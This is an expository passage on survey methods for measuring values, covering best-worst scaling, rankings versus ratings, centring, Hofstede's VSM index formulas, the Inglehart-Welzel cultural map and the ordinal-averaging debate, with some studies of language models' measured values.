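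In best-worst scaling, the respondent sees a few values at a time and picks the most and the least important, then does the same with another set. A value's score is the number of times she picked it as most important minus the number of times she picked it as least important, all divided by the number of times it appeared. If personal time appears six times and she picks it as most important four times and as least important once, it scores (4 − 1)/6 = 0.5.

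The other task in the Australian study was of this kind, and 404 people completed it. They chose from eleven sets, arranged so that each of Schwartz's ten values appeared equally often, and equally often with every other value. The averages ranged from 0.40 for benevolence to −0.55 for power, and the four values that had tied at 4.36 now averaged between 0.06 and 0.18. Lee and colleagues also mapped the values according to their correlations. The order around the map matched Schwartz's circle more closely for the best-worst scores (rank correlation 0.99) than for the raw ratings (0.73).

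The best-worst questionnaire also took 12 minutes less on average, but part of that saving must come from its being shorter. The SVS had 57 items, whereas the best-worst task represented each value by a bundle of three, such as "successful, capable, ambitious". Bundling saves time but brings back the problem of double-barrelled items, because a respondent who wants to be capable but has no ambition cannot say so. Correcting the ratings for each person's averages also gave cleaner results than the raw ratings. Lee and colleagues correlated the ten values with twenty kinds of behaviour, two for each value. The raw ratings had 86 significant correlations with behaviours that belonged to other values, compared with 28 for the best-worst scores and 20 for the corrected ratings.

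Schwartz later worked on this method too. In *Testing and Extending Schwartz Refined Value Theory Using a Best–Worst Scaling Approach*, Lee, Sneddon and colleagues reported three studies, with 784, 439 and 383 participants, that supported the theory of nineteen values. These results matter because the evidence for the nineteen values had until then come from a single rating questionnaire.

Another option is to ask respondents to compare values two at a time. *Scaled Paired Comparisons as an Alternative to Ratings and Rankings* (2025) compared this method with rating scales modelled on those of the European Social Survey, in a survey experiment on the values of liberal democracy. The paired comparisons took longer but gave more reliable and more valid measures. Ten values form 45 pairs, so for long lists researchers give each respondent only some of the comparisons and estimate the rest.

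In a forced sort, the respondent puts every value into one of several columns, each with a fixed number of places. Values in the same column are tied, but nobody can put everything at the top. The sociologist Melvin Kohn used a small version to study what parents want for their children. From a list of thirteen qualities, parents picked the three most desirable and the most desirable of those, then the three least important and the least important of those. This sorts the qualities into groups of one, two, seven, two and one.

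### Ranking and rating the same qualities

In *The measurement of values in surveys*, Alwin and Krosnick (1985) reported an experiment that compared ratings and rankings of the qualities on Kohn's list, using data from the 1980 General Social Survey (GSS), a survey of American adults. They concluded that the two methods put the qualities in a similar order for the sample as a whole, but gave different results about how individuals differ.

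*The Measurement of Values for Children* describes the same experiment in detail. Respondents were randomly assigned one of three forms. Two used Kohn's forced sort, one referring to the child as "he" and the other as "a child", but the wording made almost no difference. On the third, respondents rated each quality separately on a five-point scale from "extremely important" to "not at all important". The analysis covered 973 parents, of whom 655 had sorted the qualities and 318 had rated them.

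Both groups put honesty first and acting as a child should last. Over all thirteen qualities, the rank correlation between the two sets of averages was 0.97. The shares of parents who gave a quality a high place look less alike:

| Quality | Sorted into the top three (%) | Rated extremely important (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 66.1 | 66.0 |
| Good sense and sound judgement | 41.1 | 40.3 |
| Obeys parents | 31.6 | 44.7 |
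| Neat and clean | 6.4 | 24.8 |
| Good student | 5.8 | 23.6 |
| Acts as a child should | 3.4 | 24.8 |

Parents who sorted the qualities could put only three at the top, while parents who rated them gave the highest rating to between four and five on average. About a quarter of parents rated neatness extremely important, which didn't require them to rate anything else lower. Only one in sixteen put it in the top three when that meant leaving out another quality.

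The sorts and the ratings differed most in how the qualities related to each other. Kohn's theory sets self-direction (good judgement, curiosity, responsibility) against conformity (obedience, manners, neatness). The researchers used factor analysis to look for a few unobserved variables that could explain the correlations among the answers. In the sorts, they found a single dimension with self-direction at one end and conformity at the other. In the ratings, all thirteen qualities correlated positively, and self-direction and conformity were separate factors with a correlation of 0.68, so a parent who rated obedience high also tended to rate independence high.

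The working paper's explanation is that parents used different parts of the scale. The researchers separated this tendency from the contrast between self-direction and conformity, then tried to predict the contrast from occupational prestige, education, income, race and religion. These accounted for 44 per cent of its variation in the sorts but only 27 per cent in the ratings. Education was the strongest predictor in both. In the sorts, Protestants valued self-direction less than parents outside the two main Christian groups did, but in the ratings they valued it more, though the second difference could have been due to chance. The researchers found it hard to reject rankings in favour of ratings, but warned against generalizing to other kinds of values.

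This is fairly strong evidence that ratings blur differences between people. It is weaker evidence that self-direction and conformity are opposites, because a forced sort makes people trade values off against each other whether or not they see them as conflicting. The single dimension also fitted the data rather poorly, with a fit index of 0.66, where 1 is perfect.

Ranking makes the correlations between values negative on average. The ranks of five values always add up to 15, so their sum has zero variance. That variance equals the five variances plus twice the covariance of each pair, so the covariances must add up to a negative number. If all the ranks vary equally across people, the average correlation between two of them is −1/(*k* − 1) for *k* values, which is −0.25 for five values and −1 for two. The average for five values would be −0.25 even if everyone ranked them at random. Hino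 and Imai (2008), in *Ranking vs. Rating*, raise this problem about Inglehart's postmaterialism scale, which relies on ranking. Ratings let respondents judge each value independently, so a negative correlation between two ratings is better evidence that the values conflict.

Krosnick and Alwin reanalyzed the 1980 data in *A test of the form-resistant correlation hypothesis* to find out why the methods gave different results. They traced the difference to respondents who had rated nearly everything the same. A ranking would have made these respondents think if they were just hurrying, but it would have made them invent differences if they meant their ratings.

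### When two values matter equally

The best argument for ratings is that they let people report valuing two things equally. The respondent who gave 5 to both personal time and secure employment may care about them the same amount. If she had to rank them, she might put security first today and personal time first in two weeks, for no particular reason. Her answers would then look unreliable although her values had not changed, and the analyst would mistake an arbitrary order for a real priority.

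Defenders of rankings can point out that life also forces people to choose between values, but those choices depend on details that a ranking leaves out. A person offered a secure job with weekend work will consider how secure it is and how many weekends it takes, and a general ranking of security and free time includes neither. Most values also don't conflict every day, and someone can be honest and kind for months without having to choose between the two.

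Ratings also have practical advantages. Soutar (2021) helped develop the best-worst version of Schwartz's survey, but still says that ratings are easy to use, can handle many items and allow negative answers. Ratings can also show that one group cares more than another about everything on the list, which rankings cannot do because everyone's ranks have the same average.

The evidence on validity is mixed. Studies from around 1980, reviewed in the working paper on parents, found that rankings were slightly more consistent over time but that ratings predicted other variables somewhat better. In *Rankings, ratings and the measurement of values*, Maio, Roese and colleagues (1996) presented evidence that ratings were more valid. The 2025 results on paired comparisons favour forced choices, but the paper reporting them also mentions "valid straightlining", where respondents give identical ratings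 because they mean them.

The two formats may also suit different people. *Similarities Between Ranking and Rating Measures of Values Preferences* looked for groups with similar priorities in a Dutch survey on work values, which VSM item 1 also measures. Two similar groups appeared whether respondents rated or ranked, so the choice of format matters little for some people. The analysis also allowed for other groups that only one format would produce.

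For most surveys, it seems sensible to have people pick their most and least important values before they rate the whole list. Identical ratings are then more credible, because the respondent has at least looked for a difference. A full ranking or a best-worst task is worth the effort when researchers want to know what people would give up.

### A forced sort for language models

Language models can also call everything important. *Beyond Value Benchmarks* (Zheng, Ren and colleagues, 2026) prevented this with a forced sort. In the study, 35 people and 12 models sorted the same 140 moral statements in response to the question "As a general moral principle, to what extent is this statement worth prioritizing?" They had to place the statements in nine columns, from −4 to +4, which had room for 8, 12, 16, 20, 28, 20, 16, 12 and 8 statements.

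The 35 participants came from 22 countries, but the researchers recruited them through personal networks, and 19 were under 25. They placed the statements in the columns on a screen, which took a median of 44 minutes. The twelve models, all from 2025 or earlier, belong to the GPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Qwen families. Each model instead ranked all 140 statements in one answer, and a program divided the ranking into columns. Each did this ten times at temperature 0 and ten times at 0.7, for a total of 240 sorts.

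The analysis follows Q methodology, which the psychologist William Stephenson developed to study points of view. It correlates people rather than questions, so each factor is a way of sorting that several people share. Zheng and colleagues found three factors, which they called empathic protection (22 people), civic decency (8), and liberty and accountability (5). Leaving out any one participant hardly changed the factors.

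To compare models with people, the researchers turned each set of sorts into a map on which every statement is a point in three dimensions. For people, a statement's coordinates are its places in the three shared viewpoints. For a model, they come from the main ways in which its ten sorts differed from one another. One score, φ, rotates one map to fit the other as well as possible and then correlates the coordinates. Another, ρ, tests whether statements that lie close together on one map also do so on the other. Both would be 1 if the maps matched perfectly. The results for five of the models at temperature 0 show the range:

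| Model | Correlation between its own repeated sorts | φ | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 1.000 | undefined | undefined |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 0.997 | 0.065 | −0.033 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.728 | 0.186 | 0.029 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.599 | 0.371 | 0.176 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.473 | 0.372 | 0.105 |

The first column shows that GPT-5.1 gave noticeably different priorities each time, even at temperature 0, whereas Qwen3-32B always gave the same ones. Ratings could easily hide this difference, since a model that rates all 140 statements very important every time looks perfectly consistent. GPT-5.1's priorities also changed when the researchers paraphrased the prompt. Its average order under the new wording correlated with its average order under the original wording at only 0.10 at temperature 0 and 0.30 at temperature 0.7, though the researchers ran just three repeats per prompt.

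The scores for resemblance to people are harder to interpret. The human map shows how people disagree, while a model's map shows how its answers vary between runs, so there is no obvious reason for the two to match. A model whose answers never vary gets no score, even if it reproduces one of the human viewpoints exactly in all ten runs. Qwen3-32B has no score because its answers did not vary. In the table, φ rises as the models become less consistent.

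Zheng and colleagues also made a simpler comparison, correlating each model's average sort with the human viewpoint it most resembled. The median correlation was 0.14 and the highest was 0.33, so no model came close to any of the three viewpoints. This measure was negatively correlated with φ (−0.41), which the researchers take to mean that their maps capture something other than average priorities. The negative correlation is also a reason not to read a high φ as a sign that a model shares people's priorities. The researchers warn against using the scores to decide which models to deploy.

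The list of statements also limits the results. The researchers assigned each of the 140 statements to the value it mainly expresses. They assigned 42 to justice and the welfare of everyone, one to pleasure, and none to novelty or humility. The study therefore provides little evidence of where a model would place time for personal life.

Its fixed columns also made some placements hard to interpret. The instructions defined −4 as "extremely unacceptable", and participants had to put eight statements there, though most people would accept nearly all of the statements. In the viewpoint that 22 of the 35 people shared, one of those eight was "Protecting civil liberties is a core moral task of any just society". Those participants may have rejected it, or they may have thought it less urgent than the rest. A separate importance rating for each statement would have distinguished the two.

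## Turning ratings into value scores

Researchers usually combine ratings of several items into a score for a value or a country, and the formula determines which differences between people show up in the score. Schwartz gives a value's items equal weight and then subtracts the respondent's overall average. The VSM's manual fixes a weight for each item in advance. The Inglehart–Welzel map, a widely used chart of the world's cultures, uses weights calculated from the data.

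### Centred scores

Schwartz's procedure has three steps. First, the researcher makes sure that higher numbers mean greater importance. The ESS data files record the PVQ answer "very much like me" as 1 when it should count as 6, so the researcher subtracts each answer from 7. The researcher then averages the items for each value. If a woman answers 6, 5 and 5 to the three portraits for one value, her average is 5.33. Finally, the researcher subtracts her mean rating over all the items in the questionnaire. If that mean is 4.20, her centred score is 1.13, so she rates this value more than a point above her overall average.

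The third step can make two quite different sets of answers identical. Suppose two people each rate three values, with one item per value:

| Value | Ines: rating | Ines: centred | Tom: rating | Tom: centred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | 6 | +1 | 4 | +1 |
| Benevolence | 5 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Power | 4 | −1 | 2 | −1 |
| Mean | 5 | 0 | 3 | 0 |

If Ines simply tends to give higher ratings than Tom, centring has removed a difference in response style and left their priorities, which are the same. This fits Schwartz's theory, in which the importance of a value is relative. Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) summarize the theory this way in *Deflecting the Value Compass* and add that when two values conflict, a person's choices depend on which has priority.

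But Ines may care more than Tom about all three values. The ratings don't show which explanation is right, and centring treats the whole two-point gap as a difference in scale use. Researchers can't use centred scores to find out whether some people are more committed to their values in general, or become so as they age, because centring sets every respondent's overall mean to zero.

Centring also does not correct for a tendency to give extreme answers. Someone with this tendency might rate the three values 6, 4 and 2, while a more cautious person with the same priorities rates them 5, 4 and 3. Their centred scores are +2, 0, −2 and +1, 0, −1. Dividing each set by its standard deviation would make them equal, but it would also erase any real difference in how strongly the two people prefer one value to another.

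A centred score also depends on the other items in the list. If Ines rates a fourth value 1, her mean falls from 5 to 4, and her scores for the first three become +2, +1 and 0. She now appears to value all three more, although her ratings of them haven't changed. Researchers should therefore be wary of comparing centred scores from questionnaires with different items, such as the old and new versions of the HVS.

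None of this affects comparisons between two values of the same person, because the mean cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. Ines's self-direction exceeds her power by two points before and after centring. Similarly, the overall level of a participant's ratings matters little in a study by Rahman and colleagues, which looked at the balance between values concerned with others and values concerned with oneself. They had 200 American adults advise people facing dilemmas, in some cases after up to ten minutes of discussion with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. A control group read fixed considerations written by AI. Compared with the control group, those who had talked to a model shifted by 0.31 to 0.43 scale points towards values concerned with oneself. The shift had nearly disappeared by the next task.

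### Why centred scores correlate negatively

If every value has the same number of items, each respondent's centred scores add up to zero, so a high score on one value means lower scores on others. As with ranks, the average correlation between *k* scores with equal variance must be −1/(*k* − 1). This is −0.11 for ten values, −0.33 for the four groups at the ends of Schwartz's two axes, and −1 for two halves of the circle.

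Whether every pair of ten values correlates at 0 or at 0.5 before centring, every pair correlates at −0.11 afterwards. A negative correlation between centred scores is therefore weak evidence that two values conflict. Achievement and benevolence, which are opposite each other on the circle, should correlate well below −0.11, and neighbours such as power and achievement should correlate above it.

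The same constraint applies to group differences. Suppose that older people rate tradition, conformity and security one point higher than younger people do, and rate the other seven values the same. Their mean over all ten values is then 0.3 higher. After centring, older people score 0.7 higher on the three values and 0.3 lower on the other seven. Pleasure, one of the seven, therefore has a lower priority among older people, even though both groups rate it the same. A researcher might misread the lower score as evidence that people care less about pleasure as they age.

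The constraint also complicates regression, which estimates how much each of several variables contributes to an outcome. Any nine centred scores determine the tenth, so a regression cannot separate the contributions of all ten. In his scoring instructions, Schwartz warns against entering all ten together and recommends raw scores for factor analysis. Centred scores are better suited to comparing the priorities of groups, or to correlating one value at a time with something outside the questionnaire, such as voting.

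### The VSM formulas

The VSM has six indices, each calculated from four of its 24 items. In the formulas, m01 is a sample's mean answer to item 1, m02 is the mean for item 2, and so on.

| Index | Formula, before the constant | What a high score is meant to show |
|---|---|---|
| Power distance | 35(m07 − m02) + 25(m20 − m23) | People with less power accept and expect inequality |
| Individualism | 35(m04 − m01) + 35(m09 − m06) | People look after themselves and their immediate families |
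| Masculinity | 35(m05 − m03) + 35(m08 − m10) | Achievement, assertiveness and material success matter |
| Uncertainty avoidance | 40(m18 − m15) + 25(m21 − m24) | Uncertain and ambiguous situations make people uncomfortable |
| Long-term orientation | 40(m13 − m14) + 25(m19 − m22) | People save and study for the future |
| Indulgence | 35(m12 − m11) + 40(m17 − m16) | People are free to enjoy life and have fun |

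*Calibrated to Whom?* credits these formulas to the 2013 manual by Hofstede and his colleague Michael Minkov. *Cultural Value Differences of LLMs* (Zhong, Yun and Sun, 2024) lists the same weights.

For individualism, the four items are time for personal life (1), secure employment (4), interesting work (6) and a job that family and friends respect (9). Suppose a sample's means are m01 = 1.6, m04 = 2.1, m06 = 1.9 and m09 = 2.8. The index is 35 × (2.1 − 1.6) + 35 × (2.8 − 1.9) = 17.5 + 31.5 = 49, before adding the constant. A low rating means high importance, so the sample scores as individualist because respondents value personal time more than security, and interesting work more than a respected job.

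The weights turn small differences in ratings into large differences in scores. If the mean for personal time rose from 1.6 to 2.6, one step less important on the scale, the index would fall by 35 points, from 49 to 14. If five people out of fifty circled 2 instead of 1, the mean would rise by 0.1 and the index would fall by 3.5 points.

Because the formula consists of differences, it removes the overall level of the ratings without centring. If everyone in the sample circled one number higher on all four items, the index would still be 49. Using differences also means that a country can score as more individualist even if its people value personal time no more than before. If people stopped worrying about losing their jobs and the mean for secure employment moved from 2.1 to 2.6, the index would rise by 17.5 points. The index measures the importance of personal time only relative to three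 other job features, which Hofstede chose.

The manual is a safer source for the formulas than later papers, some of which contain errors. *Cultural Alignment in Large Language Models Using Soft Prompt Tuning* (2025) prints 25 instead of 35 in the second half of the masculinity formula. The table of weights in *Large Language Models as Superpositions of Cultural Perspectives* (2023) gives 35 instead of 25 for the second half of power distance. Gerlach and Eriksson, who also took their weights from the manual, give 25. Using 35 changes the power distance score by ten points if the means of items 20 and 23 differ by one point.

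Gerlach and Eriksson instead reverse items 1 and 6, replacing each mean *m* with 6 − *m*, and then add up the four weighted items. In the example, this gives 469 instead of 49. The extra 420 is the same for every country, so differences between countries stay the same.

### The constant and the range of scores

Researchers may add any constant to an index, as long as they add the same one for every sample. They usually choose one that brings the scores into a convenient range. Suppose the sample that scored 49 was American, and a matched Chinese sample scored 12. Hofstede's published individualism score for the United States is 91, so a researcher could add 42 to both scores and report 91 and 54. The study would have measured only the difference of 37. The American score would match the published one because the researcher chose the constant to make it match, and the Chinese score of 54 would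 not be evidence against China's published score of 20.

The constant matters whenever someone compares scores from separate studies. A table in *Calibrated to Whom?* lists Saudi Arabia's indulgence score as 52 in Hofstede's profile and 14 in a 2021 study by Almutairi and colleagues. Saudi Arabia is therefore either 16 or 54 points below the published American score of 68. The difference between the two Saudi scores could come from a change in Saudi values, different samples, or a different constant, and readers can't tell which from the scores alone.

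The indices can fall outside the range 0 to 100, contrary to a common misunderstanding. *Cultural Alignment in Large Language Models Using Soft Prompt Tuning* describes the weights as bringing the answers onto a 0-to-100 scale, but the weights don't guarantee this. Before the constant is added, individualism can in principle be anything from −280 to 280. According to Geert Hofstede BV's *Dimension data matrix* (2015), Malaysia and Slovakia had published scores of 104 on power distance, and Slovakia had 110 on masculinity. In 2014 the publishers prepared a modified version of the data that cut all three scores to 100 for users who wanted a bounded scale.

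Some studies of language models, such as *Large Language Models as Superpositions of Cultural Perspectives*, set the constant to zero. This doesn't affect comparisons between a model's answers under different prompts, but a gap between the model's score and a published country score then means little. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) instead normalized the models' scores to between 0 and 100 to conform to the published ones. Unlike adding a constant, normalizing can change the differences between scores. If a model's scores for ten simulated countries lie between 40 and 52, stretching them to fill the range from 0 to 100 makes each difference about eight times as large and hides how little the model distinguished the countries.

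Filling in answers can have a similar effect on the scores. Zhong and colleagues gave the VSM to six language models but assigned the middle answer, 3, to items 15 and 18, which are about the respondent's nerves and health. It's reasonable not to ask a model about its health, but the uncertainty avoidance formula subtracts one of these items from the other and multiplies the result by 40, so this half of the index was zero for every model and every simulated nationality. Across nine nationalities, the models' uncertainty avoidance scores had standard deviations between 0.9 and 9.1, compared with 27.5 in Hofstede's scores for the same countries. The other five indices also varied less than in the human data, so the models did differentiate little between nationalities, but the fixed answers contributed to the low variation in uncertainty avoidance.

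### Why the VSM is for matched groups

The manual defines the indices for sample means, not for individuals. One person's answers are all whole numbers, so an individual's individualism score could change only in steps of 35. More fundamentally, Hofstede used factor analysis to group questions that correlate across societies, as *Cultural Alignment in Large Language Models* (2023) explains. Countries where people care more about personal time may be countries where they care less about secure employment, even if the two ratings are unrelated among people within each country. The formula would then describe a real difference between countries, but applying it to one respondent would combine unrelated answers.

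For this reason, the VSM is restricted to comparing matched samples from different societies. These samples should be alike in gender, age, education and occupation and differ only in nationality. *Cultural Alignment in Large Language Models* gives the example of an Italian chef and a Japanese engineer, who cannot be compared because any difference could be due to their jobs. Geert Hofstede BV also rules out comparing organizations or occupations.

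In *Replicating and Extending Cross-National Value Studies* (2013), Hofstede discussed a case where researchers had ignored this rule. Oliver Fischer and Ahmad Al-Issa had given an earlier version of the VSM to 329 students from seven Arab societies at a university in the United Arab Emirates. They were surprised that the average scores did not match Hofstede's scores for the Arabic-speaking region, which came from 141 questionnaires that IBM employees completed between 1967 and 1973. Hofstede replied that only a match between students and IBM employees would have been surprising. He argued that new studies cannot be expected to reproduce his published scores, although they usually reproduce the differences between countries.

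He considered the comparison among the seven groups of students more or less valid, and linked their scores to how the Arab Spring had affected each country. That seems too confident, because the smallest group had 24 students and the study did not report how many were women, which Hofstede says affects the masculinity score.

Sample size matters because the weights are large. If the answers to each of the four individualism items have a standard deviation of 0.8 and are unrelated across items, the standard error of the index (its typical error due to chance) is 56 divided by the square root of the number of respondents.

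| Respondents per country | Standard error | 95 per cent margin |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12.5 | ±25 |
| 50 | 7.9 | ±16 |
| 377 | 2.9 | ±6 |

According to *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior*, the VSM's instructions require at least 20 respondents per population and at least ten populations. Gerlach and Eriksson report a recommended sample size of 50, and their own median was 377 people per country. With 20 respondents in each of two countries, chance alone could easily produce a difference of 30 points. *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior* used simulated populations of exactly 20 and two countries for reference. Larger samples reduce this error, but they do not improve the poor consistency between items that Gerlach and Eriksson found.

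### How the cultural map works

Inglehart and his fellow political scientist Christian Welzel placed countries on a map with two axes. The horizontal axis runs from survival to self-expression values, and the vertical axis from traditional to secular-rational values. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (Nguyen and Ahmad, 2026) describes how to rebuild the map from the Integrated Values Survey, which merges the WVS with the European Values Study.

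The first step is to select ten questions. Eight cover happiness, trust in people, respect for authority, signing petitions, the importance of God, whether homosexuality and abortion can be justified, and national pride. The other two are short indices of postmaterialism and autonomy. Only the question about God is an importance rating, and the WVS questions on the importance of family, work and leisure are not included.

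Next, the researcher calculates each country's mean answer to every question. Only countries with data on all ten questions are included, which left Nguyen and Ahmad with 88. Tao and colleagues, whose method they followed, had reported 107 in an earlier study of language models.

The researcher then standardizes the means because the questions use different scales. Suppose the average country has a mean of 7 for the importance of God, with a standard deviation of 2 across countries. A country with a mean of 5 then scores −1 on this question. Without this step, questions with ten answer options would count for more than questions with two or three because their numbers vary more.

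The fourth step is principal component analysis, which condenses many correlated variables into a few weighted sums. The first component is the weighted sum of the ten standardized scores that varies most across countries. The second captures as much of the remaining variation as possible without correlating with the first. The correlations between the scores determine the weights, so the researcher doesn't choose them. If countries where more people sign petitions also tend to have happier and more trusting people, the questions about petitions, happiness and trust will receive similar weights on the same component.

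Finally, the researcher converts the two components to the coordinates of the published map. Nguyen and Ahmad use x = 1.81 × PC1 + 0.38 and y = 1.61 × PC2 − 0.01, where PC1 and PC2 are the first and second components. This moves and stretches the map but keeps the countries in the same order along each axis.

To simplify, suppose the first component used only three questions, with weights of 0.5 for signing petitions, −0.4 for the importance of God and 0.3 for happiness. A country with standardized scores of 1, −1 and 0.5 on these questions would have a first component score of 0.5 + 0.4 + 0.15 = 1.05, so its position on the map would be x = 1.81 × 1.05 + 0.38 = 2.28. If its second component score were 0.2, then y would be 0.31.

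Another country could reach the same horizontal position with different answers. If its petition-signing were average and it scored −1.5 for the importance of God and 1.5 for happiness, it would also get 0.6 + 0.45 = 1.05. Two countries close together on the map can therefore differ considerably on particular questions, so the answers to those questions are a better guide to what people there think about God or petitions.

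The weights also depend on which countries are in the data. Leaving out a group of European countries changes the averages, the standard deviations and the correlations between questions. The components then change slightly, and the formulas for x and y may no longer reproduce the published positions exactly. This hardly matters for broad contrasts between regions, but it is a reason to be cautious about interpreting small distances.

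The map was built for averages of whole populations, which rarely reach the ends of a scale. A single person or language model can give extreme answers to every question and land far from every country on the map, as some of the models in Nguyen and Ahmad's study did.

### Whether ordinal answers may be averaged

All three procedures average numbers that stand for ordered answers, which assumes that the steps between neighbouring answers are equal. In the example of Ines and Tom, centring treats her step from 5 ("like me" in the PVQ) to 4 ("somewhat like me") as equal to his step from 3 ("a little like me") to 2 ("not like me"). Ines and Tom have identical priorities only if these steps are the same size.

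In *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models* (2018), Torrin Liddell and John Kruschke argued that averaging ratings causes errors. They found that every article they examined in three leading psychology journals that mentioned Likert scales and analysed ordinal data treated the answers as if they were measurements like length. They showed that this could make researchers find differences that don't exist, miss differences that do, and reverse the order of two groups.

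One of their errors arises when two groups have the same underlying average but one is more varied. The invented numbers below show how this could happen in two towns with VSM item 1, recoded so that 5 is the highest importance. The average intensity with which people value personal time is 0 in both towns, but the standard deviation is 1 in town A and 2 in town B, where people disagree more. Both towns have thresholds of −2, −1.5, −1 and 0, as in the first section's example of a value that almost everyone endorses.

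| Answer | Town A (%) | Town B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 5, of utmost importance | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| 4, very important | 34.1 | 19.1 |
| 3, of moderate importance | 9.2 | 8.2 |
| 2, of little importance | 4.4 | 6.8 |
| 1, of very little or no importance | 2.3 | 15.9 |
| Mean answer | 4.25 | 3.81 |

The means differ by almost half a point, although the underlying averages are equal. People in town B who value personal time intensely can answer no higher than 5, while those who care little about it can still lower the town's mean. With 100 respondents in each town, a standard t-test would give a significant difference about 70 per cent of the time. In the VSM, the gap would amount to about 16 points of individualism. If town B's underlying average were 0.2, slightly higher than town A's, its mean answer would still be lower, at 3.93, and the researcher would rank the towns in the wrong order.

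An ordered-probit model avoids this error by estimating the underlying distribution instead of averaging the answers. It uses the threshold model from the first section, with normally distributed intensities. Software finds the averages, standard deviations and thresholds that make the observed answers most likely. Since intensity has no natural unit, the researcher sets one group's average to 0 and its standard deviation to 1.

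With the two towns, most of this can be done by hand. In town A, 2.3 per cent of people chose the lowest answer and 6.7 per cent chose one of the lowest two. On a standard normal curve, 2.3 per cent of cases lie below −2 and 6.7 per cent below −1.5, so these are the first two thresholds. The same calculation for town B gives different positions:

| Boundary between answers | Share below it in A (%) | Position in A | Share below it in B (%) | Position in B |
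|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 2.3 | −2 | 15.9 | −1 |
| 2 and 3 | 6.7 | −1.5 | 22.7 | −0.75 |
| 3 and 4 | 15.9 | −1 | 30.9 | −0.5 |
| 4 and 5 | 50.0 | 0 | 50.0 | 0 |

Each position in town B is half the position in town A. If the thresholds are the same in both towns, people in town B are twice as spread out around the same average. The model has recovered the averages and standard deviations used to generate the answers. With real data, the pattern would not be exact, and the software would look for the closest fit.

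The comparison depends on both towns sharing the same thresholds. Town B's answers would look exactly the same if its people were no more varied than town A's but were more inclined to choose the lowest answers. With only one item, the model cannot distinguish this difference in response style from a difference in values. It replaces the assumption of equal steps with more plausible assumptions about the thresholds and the shape of the distribution.

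The best-known defence of averaging is *Likert scales, levels of measurement and the "laws" of statistics* (2010), by Geoff Norman, who works on medical education. He argued that decades of research had shown that t-tests and similar methods give nearly correct error rates even when the data are skewed or far from a normal distribution. He also found that ordinary correlations in real ratings were almost identical to correlations based only on ranks, and pointed out that it is more reasonable to assume equal steps in a score that adds up many items than in a single item. Few people object when examiners add up right and wrong answers to get a test score.

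Norman is right that a t-test can reliably detect whether two sets of numbers have different means, as they do in the example of the towns. But a researcher would be wrong to conclude from this difference that people in town A value personal time more on average. Neither the t-test's robustness nor adding items, which Liddell and Kruschke also tested, prevents this mistake. If a researcher averaged five items with the same thresholds, the gap of almost half a point would remain, and because random error would shrink, the difference would be statistically significant more often.

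The mean answer is still useful. In town B, 16 per cent of people consider personal time unimportant, compared with 2 per cent in town A, and an employer planning shifts might care about that more than about the average of an unobserved intensity. The error is to treat a difference in spread as a difference in average.

In many studies, averaging does little harm. If two groups share the same thresholds and are equally varied, the group with the higher underlying average also has the higher mean answer, however unequal the steps are. Unequal spread also creates no false difference if the groups have the same underlying average and the thresholds lie symmetrically around it. With thresholds at −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, both towns would have a mean answer of exactly 3. The risk of a misleading comparison is greatest when answers crowd at one end of the scale and one group is much more varied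 than the other. Importance ratings often crowd at the top, so researchers should report the full distribution of answers as well as the mean, and check any important difference with an ordinal model.

The size of a difference in mean answers is less trustworthy than its direction. With the thresholds from the example and a standard deviation of 1, raising the underlying average from 0 to 0.5 raises the mean answer by 0.34. Raising it from 0.5 to 1 adds 0.22, and from 1 to 1.5 only 0.11. If a campaign for shorter working hours increased the importance of personal time equally in two countries, the mean answer would rise less in the country that already valued it highly. The campaign would then wrongly appear to have worked better in the other country.

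## Comparing ratings across countries and languages

Suppose office workers in two countries rate the importance of time for personal life (VSM item 1), and the means are 4.4 and 4.0 after recoding so that 5 is the highest importance. This gap alone moves the individualism index by 14 points. People in the first country may care more about time for personal life. But the respondents there may also use the scale differently, compare themselves with different people, have read a stronger word in translation, or be younger on average.

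### Habits of answering

A response style is a habit of using the scale in a certain way regardless of the question. Some people favour the ends of the scale, some favour the middle, and some agree with most statements or rate most things highly. If half of a sample would circle 5 on item 1, but a fifth of that half circle 4 to avoid the end of the scale, the mean falls by 0.1.

People's habits in answering rating-scale questions differ between countries. In 1995 Chuansheng Chen, Shin-ying Lee and Harold Stevenson compared more than 5,000 secondary-school students in Japan, Taiwan, Canada and the United States. The Japanese and Taiwanese students chose the midpoint more often than the North Americans, and the American students chose the extremes more often than the other three groups. The differences were small and rarely changed which country had the higher mean. In 2004 Hester van Herk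 and colleagues found that people in Greece, Italy and Spain agreed more often and gave more extreme answers than people in Britain, France and Germany. The behavior people reported did not show matching differences, which suggests that the differences in ratings came from habits of answering.

The number of points on a scale can also affect comparisons between groups. In a 1989 study of US Navy personnel by Harry Hui and Harry Triandis, Hispanic participants chose extreme answers more often than others on five-point scales, but the difference largely disappeared on ten-point scales. A gap between two groups on the VSM might therefore shrink on a longer scale.

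Replication Index's *Cross-Cultural Comparisons of Personality* (2020) describes a related habit, halo bias, the tendency to rate oneself favourably on every trait. It strongly influenced American answers, and after a correction for it, Japanese respondents scored higher than Americans on conscientiousness, extraversion and openness to experience. This is a blog's analysis of personality ratings, so it's only indirect evidence about values. Like centring, the correction assumes that a general tendency towards high ratings is bias.

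### Comparison with the people around one

Heine, Lehman and colleagues argued in *What's Wrong with Cross-Cultural Comparisons of Subjective Likert Scales?* (2002) that people judge their own values and traits by comparing themselves with the people around them. They called this the reference-group effect. For example, a woman who leaves work at seven while her colleagues stay until ten may conclude that she cares a great deal about her evenings. People judge their height in the same way. A man of 175 cm may feel tall in a country where the average man is 173 cm, while a man of 180 cm may feel short where the average is 183 cm.

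Many scholars describe East Asians as more interdependent (concerned with relationships and obligations) and North Americans as more independent. But when the researchers collected 76 published comparisons of questionnaire scores, only 42 pointed in the expected direction and 34 pointed the other way, which is no better than chance. They then asked 14 university specialists on Japan, who had spent an average of 24 years there, to judge 23 items from a standard questionnaire. On 16 items, the specialists agreed almost unanimously about which answer was more typical of Japanese people and which of North Americans.

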